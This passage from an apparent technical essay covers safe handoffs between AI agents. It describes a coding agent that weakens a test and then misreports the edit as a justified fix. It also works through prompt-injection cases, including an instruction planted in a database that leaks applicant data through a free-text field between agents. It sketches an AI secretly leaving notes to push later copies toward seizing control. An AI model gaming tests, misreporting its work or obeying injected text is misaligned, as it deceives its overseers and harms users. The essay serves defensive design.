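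The operator can also continue the test after the handoff by having someone check a sample of the successor's real work and comparing its failure rate with the trial's. Suppose the trial had no failures in 300 runs, but the first 50 real tasks have 3. If the true rate were 1%, three or more failures would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The operator should then pause the successor and find out how the real work differs from the trial. The successor may have recognised the trial, the real tasks may be harder, or the context may have changed since the trial ended.

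## What should be allowed across the boundary between the two models?

The successor should receive something as fact only if someone has checked it against a source that the first model could not change. It can rebuild plans and summaries from the original task. Claims supported only by the first model's output should be kept where the successor can't act on them. Applying this rule takes time and can remove useful warnings, so starting again is often better on short tasks.

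### A wrong message in the right format

Designers of flight computers have to stop one broken unit from damaging the rest. Lala and Harper (1994), in *Architectures for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, divide a system into fault-containment regions. A region keeps working whatever goes wrong outside it, and a fault inside it can't make outside hardware fail. Each region needs its own power supply and clock, and enough electrical isolation to survive a short circuit, so in practice a region is a whole computer.

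This isolation doesn't stop wrong data. Suppose three computers calculate how far to move a control surface on an aircraft's tail, and a fault makes one of them output 20 degrees instead of 2. The message has the correct format and arrives over a working wire, so the motor would move the surface 20 degrees.

Lala and Harper therefore add error containment. At several stages the system compares the three computers' answers and passes on the majority answer. Each computer also has a switch on its outputs that only a majority of the computers can change, so two working computers can cut off a faulty one. The design doesn't depend on a broken computer behaving in any particular way, and it allows for behaviour that looks intelligent and malicious.

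Kopetz (2004) explains in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* that the part that detects an error also has to be in a different region from the part that failed. Researchers deliberately caused faults in networked computers that had to send messages at fixed times. Without a detector, a computer kept sending at the wrong times about once for every 50 failures in which it went silent. A detector attached to the computer reduced this to about once for every 1,000. The researchers saw no such failures with an independent detector in the network.

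Those figures cover only timing, which a detector can check against a schedule. The schedule can't show whether a number is right, so *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2003) also relies on a majority vote.

Receivers can also disagree about whether to accept a borderline message. Kopetz describes a car in which the two left brakes accept a slightly faulty command and the two right brakes reject it, so the car turns. A single check in the network prevents this by either cleaning up the signal or blocking it for everyone. Similarly, if several agents will inherit the same notes, it makes sense to check them once at the boundary instead of leaving each agent to decide which to accept.

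### Where the boundary runs in a handoff

Replacing a model gives the successor something like hardware isolation, because the two models have separate weights and a failure in one can't change the other's weights. But the successor still receives the note "test was faulty, fixed" as ordinary text.

The failure may extend beyond the first model to everything it could write to, such as its notes, the edited files and the test suite. A passing test suite, or the first model's own report that it verified its work, is therefore not an independent check on that work.

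Sources outside the unit include the software's log of the user's messages, the operator's list of permissions, and original files in version control (provided that the agent couldn't rewrite the history). An operator can use them to sort the material:

- **Checkable against an outside source:** code, test files, tool results, quotations from the user.
- **Rebuildable from the original task:** plans, lists of requirements, summaries of progress.
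- **Vouched for only by the first model:** its goals, its interpretations, and permissions it says it received.

Permissions need particular care because they can outlast their purpose. Ding and colleagues suggest checking what authorises each stored item to influence an action, who may use it and where it came from. Their example is a saved credential that still works long after the user meant it to expire.

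A permission can also be too broad. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a user who approves an email reply, but the approval covers whatever email the agent sends next. An injected instruction causes the agent to send private data first under that approval, and the user's own reply never goes out. Approving the exact text would have stopped the agent from sending different data. Likewise, a successor should inherit "the developer approved this change to this test" only if it can be confirmed in the log, and should never inherit a general permission to edit tests.

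The table sorts the coding agent's material at step 40. To make the case harder, suppose its notes also claim that the developer agreed to test changes. "Quarantine" means keeping an item where the successor can't read it directly.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's messages | Pass | The software's log has the exact words |
| Original 48 tests | Pass | Version control has copies from before the edit |
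| Edited date test | Discard | Nothing in the developer's messages asks for the change |
| Export code | Pass if it passes the original export tests | The check doesn't rely on the first model |
| Date code written after step 12 | Rebuild | The agent tested it only against the weakened test |
| Plan | Rebuild | The successor can write one from the developer's messages |
| "Test was faulty, fixed" | Quarantine | Only the first model vouches for it, but part of it may be true |
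| "Developer agreed to test changes" | Discard | The log has no such message |
| Access token | Discard | The operator can issue a new one with fewer rights |
| Conversation and reasoning | Quarantine | People investigating the failure may need them |

The misleading note shows why quarantine is useful. The date test does contradict the specification, so discarding the note would lose a good lead, but passing it on would also give the successor an excuse for the edit. The operator can rewrite the note as a question, "Does the date test agree with the specification?", which the successor can answer by reading both.

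### Designs that limit what old text can do

Researchers have developed ways to let an agent use text without following instructions in it, mainly to stop prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. An operator can apply these patterns to a handoff by treating the first model's record as untrusted text.

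| Pattern | At a handoff | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model reads the record and can only choose "continue", "restart" or "ask the developer" | It makes the wrong choice |
| Plan, then execute | The successor fixes its list of actions before it reads the record | The record changes the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each old file and answers one yes-or-no question | A bad file produces a wrong answer about itself |
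| Dual model | A model without tools reads the record, and the successor uses its answers without seeing unchecked text | The answers are wrong |
| Code, then execute | The successor writes a program that processes the old material | The material changes the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the record after turning it into a list of tests to rerun | The list leaves out a test |

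Several of these patterns depend on fixed-format fields. If a field can contain only one of the 48 test names and one of three results (passed, failed or not run), it has 144 possible values, and none of them is an instruction. The value can still be false. A field could read "Date test: passed" when the test did not pass, and the successor has to rerun the original test to find out.

Even short free text can carry a harmful instruction from one model to the other. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a model without tools could convert untrusted documentation into a strict description of a program's functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive strict enough formatting, but the name "edit_tests_until_they_all_pass" is an instruction that fits within the limit. Having the model choose from a list drawn up by the operator's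 software is safer than limiting the length of its text.

A model without tools can read the whole record and answer the successor's questions about it, but its answers may be wrong. If the successor asks whether the first model changed any tests, the model reading the record can find the edit at step 12, but if asked whether the edit was justified, it may repeat the first model's excuse. Questions about what the first model did are safer than questions about whether its actions were right, because the operator can check what happened against the files.

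Origin labels record who wrote each piece of text. In a strict system, anything the software computes from untrusted text is also untrusted. A summary that mixes the developer's restrictions with the agent's claims would then be untrusted as a whole, so the software should label and store the restrictions before compaction. It must also add the labels as the text arrives, because identifying the authors afterwards by asking the first model would mean relying again on a model that may have failed.

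A label protects the successor only if software enforces it. Dongol notes that attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve defences, including one that marks untrusted text but relies on the model to act on the marking.

Software can also mislabel data, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and then changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable doesn't change and keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A system that updates labels only when the program changes a variable will miss this leak.

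The software can also remove tools before the successor reads any untrusted text. Dongol studied agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. For these agents, if the software permanently removes every injectable tool before the first untrusted text arrives, a single injected call can't leak anything the agent wouldn't otherwise have revealed. If the software removes the tools later, an injection can call them first.

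The proof covers leaks rather than bad edits, but the same order makes sense in a handoff. The operator can make the test files read-only before the successor opens the old notes. Then a successor that picks up the habit of editing tests can't change those files, though it also can't correct a faulty test without asking. Dongol points out that an agent with no permitted actions would count as perfectly secure, so an operator has to measure separately whether the agent still finishes its work.

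### CaMeL and its price

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines several of these ideas:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task.
2. When the program needs something from an email or web page, a second model without tools reads it and returns a value.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check security rules before each tool call.

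Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new action. For a handoff, an operator would give the planning model the developer's messages and treat everything from the first model as outside text.

*CapLite* (2026) tested defences on small models, and CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks. The defence that *CapLite* proposes let through none and completed the same share of tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. Three less strict defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more of the tasks under attack, but let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks.

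Models complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL cut success on ordinary tasks by more than half with the older GPT-4o mini.

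The security rules add to the loss. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on banking tasks, it completed 18 of 48 with the rules on, about half as many as with them off. The rules made many tasks impossible, including some that asked the agent to act on a file's contents.

Planning everything in advance also requires a lot of text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents carried out 17 tasks by operating a computer's screen and controls. Their output rose from about 13,000 tokens without a defence to 456,000 with CaMeL, because the plans had to cover many situations that might never arise.

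None of these evaluations replaced a model partway through a task, so we don't know how much using CaMeL for a handoff would reduce performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a program before it saw the data. A successor repairing half-finished code would often have this problem, since it learns what needs fixing as it works.

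Keeping old text out of the context doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The defence in *AgentSys* kept the reasoning from subtasks out of the main agent's memory, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than one with no defence. Consistent with this, strong successors in *The Handoff Tax* did better when they didn't receive the weak model's trajectory. An operator could therefore have the successor plan from clean material and revise its plan as it works, using a model without tools only for questions about the old record. This gives up CaMeL's guarantee but avoids the main reason CaMeL fails tasks.

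### Where free text gets through

A single free-text field between two protected agents can defeat their protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept this text away from their planning models. But the coordinator asked a third agent to "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and pasted the summary into the request. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email.

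The researchers fixed this by giving each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps everything from tool results out of the instruction channel, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data channel. In tests with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and none with the two channels. All the successful attacks on the separately protected agents had passed from one agent to another inside an instruction.

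A handoff can easily repeat the coordinator's mistake. If the software starts the successor with "Continue this task. Progress so far:" and pastes in the first model's summary, the summary gains the authority of a user's request. The opening message should contain only the operator's and the user's words, and the summary should arrive separately as data.

The operator can also give old text authority on purpose. In one banking task that Garby and colleagues used, the agent was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's security rules off, its planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, which put whoever wrote the file in control. An operator who tells a replacement model to "carry on with the plan in the notes" is making the same kind of request.

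The agent that Garby and colleagues built can mark untrusted text as trusted when a task requires it, and anyone reviewing the program can see the mark. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Once the user has told the agent to obey the file, a label showing where the text came from can't establish whether the payment request is correct. Similarly, if an operator tells a successor model to trust its predecessor's interpretation, labeling the interpretation's origin doesn't make it correct.

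### Values that spread through shared memory

A boundary at the moment of replacement may be too late if many agents share a memory store. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that such a store could make a rare unwanted value common. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that usually behaves well occasionally acts on an unwanted value.
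2. If the value concerns long-term influence, the AI has a reason to leave notes that will make later copies share it. Most other values give it no such reason.
3. Later copies read the notes, and some of them write more, so this kind of value spreads more than others.
4. Tests before release miss the problem because they can't reproduce a memory that has built up over months of use.

In the essay's example, an AI dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It expects the developer to object to the cost of improvements, so it secretly leaves a note encouraging later copies to pursue them. After enough copying, the aim might become strong enough to motivate the AI to take control from the developer.

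The third step depends on how many new notes each note produces. Suppose each affected session leads to an average of *r* further affected sessions. Starting from one session, the expected number in round *k* is *r*^*k*. To take invented figures, if *r* is 1.5, the tenth round has about 58 affected sessions. If a new model is half as likely to pass the value on, *r* falls to 0.75 and the expected number in the tenth round is only 0.06. A defence can therefore stop the spread without catching every note, if it brings *r* below 1.

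Redwood Research suggests keeping several separate memory stores, deleting memories regularly, repeating safety tests during use and asking the AI to look for suspicious notes. It also proposes using a copy of the same AI, without access to the memory, as a monitor. After a replacement, an operator could use a memory-free copy of the successor as the monitor.

The essay also points out problems with its own proposals. An AI that agrees with a note may not report it, and a monitor without the memory may lack the context to recognise a bad action. Storing memories as readable text makes them easier to inspect but may be less efficient, and an AI could still hide a message in the text. Work on controlling an actively hostile AI should also cover this risk, which weakens the case for a separate research effort.

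The most serious objection is that the risk was speculative. When the essay appeared, its author knew of no clear example and thought research might be more productive once models made better use of long-term memory. Two cases partly answer this objection. Das and colleagues passed on harmful goals through notes, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes about concealment during training. But Das and colleagues gave the first session its goal, and neither case shows a rare value becoming common over many sessions. The first two steps now look more plausible, but the third remains largely untested.

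### When a fresh start is cheaper

A strict boundary makes the successor repeat work. It can also lose restrictions the user set, although the operator can largely avoid this by passing on the user's messages word for word. If the user gave a restriction by phone and only the agent's notes record it, it should be quarantined until the user confirms it.

Warnings about dead ends are harder to replace. Suppose the first model wrote that a date library can't read years before 1900. The warning may save the successor an hour if it is true, but may steer it away from the best solution if it is false. The operator can pass on the command that failed instead of the conclusion, and the successor can rerun the command in a few seconds.

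Sorting has its own cost, so an operator can compare it with the cost of starting again. A fresh start is cheaper when

*R* < *K* + (*h* − *f*) × *L*,

where *R* is the cost of repeating the useful work, *K* is the cost of sorting and checking, *h* and *f* are the chances of failure after a checked handoff and after a fresh start, and *L* is the cost of a failure. The table uses invented figures.

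| | Forty-step coding task | Month-long data project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work (*R*) | $5 | $3,000 |
| Sorting and checking (*K*) | $40 | $400 |
| Extra risk of failure (*h* − *f*) | 3 points | 3 points |
| Cost of a failure (*L*) | $500 | $10,000 |
| Total cost of the handoff | $55 | $700 |
| Cheaper choice | Fresh start | Handoff |

In the coding task, half an hour of a developer's time costs more than running the successor from the beginning. If the first model did better work than the successor would, *h* may be lower than *f*, which favours a handoff. Suspected deception favours a fresh start because the operator has to check even the items that look fine, which raises *K*.

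Even if the successor starts fresh, it needs the list of outside actions. The operator should first ask the developer whether the date test or the specification is right.
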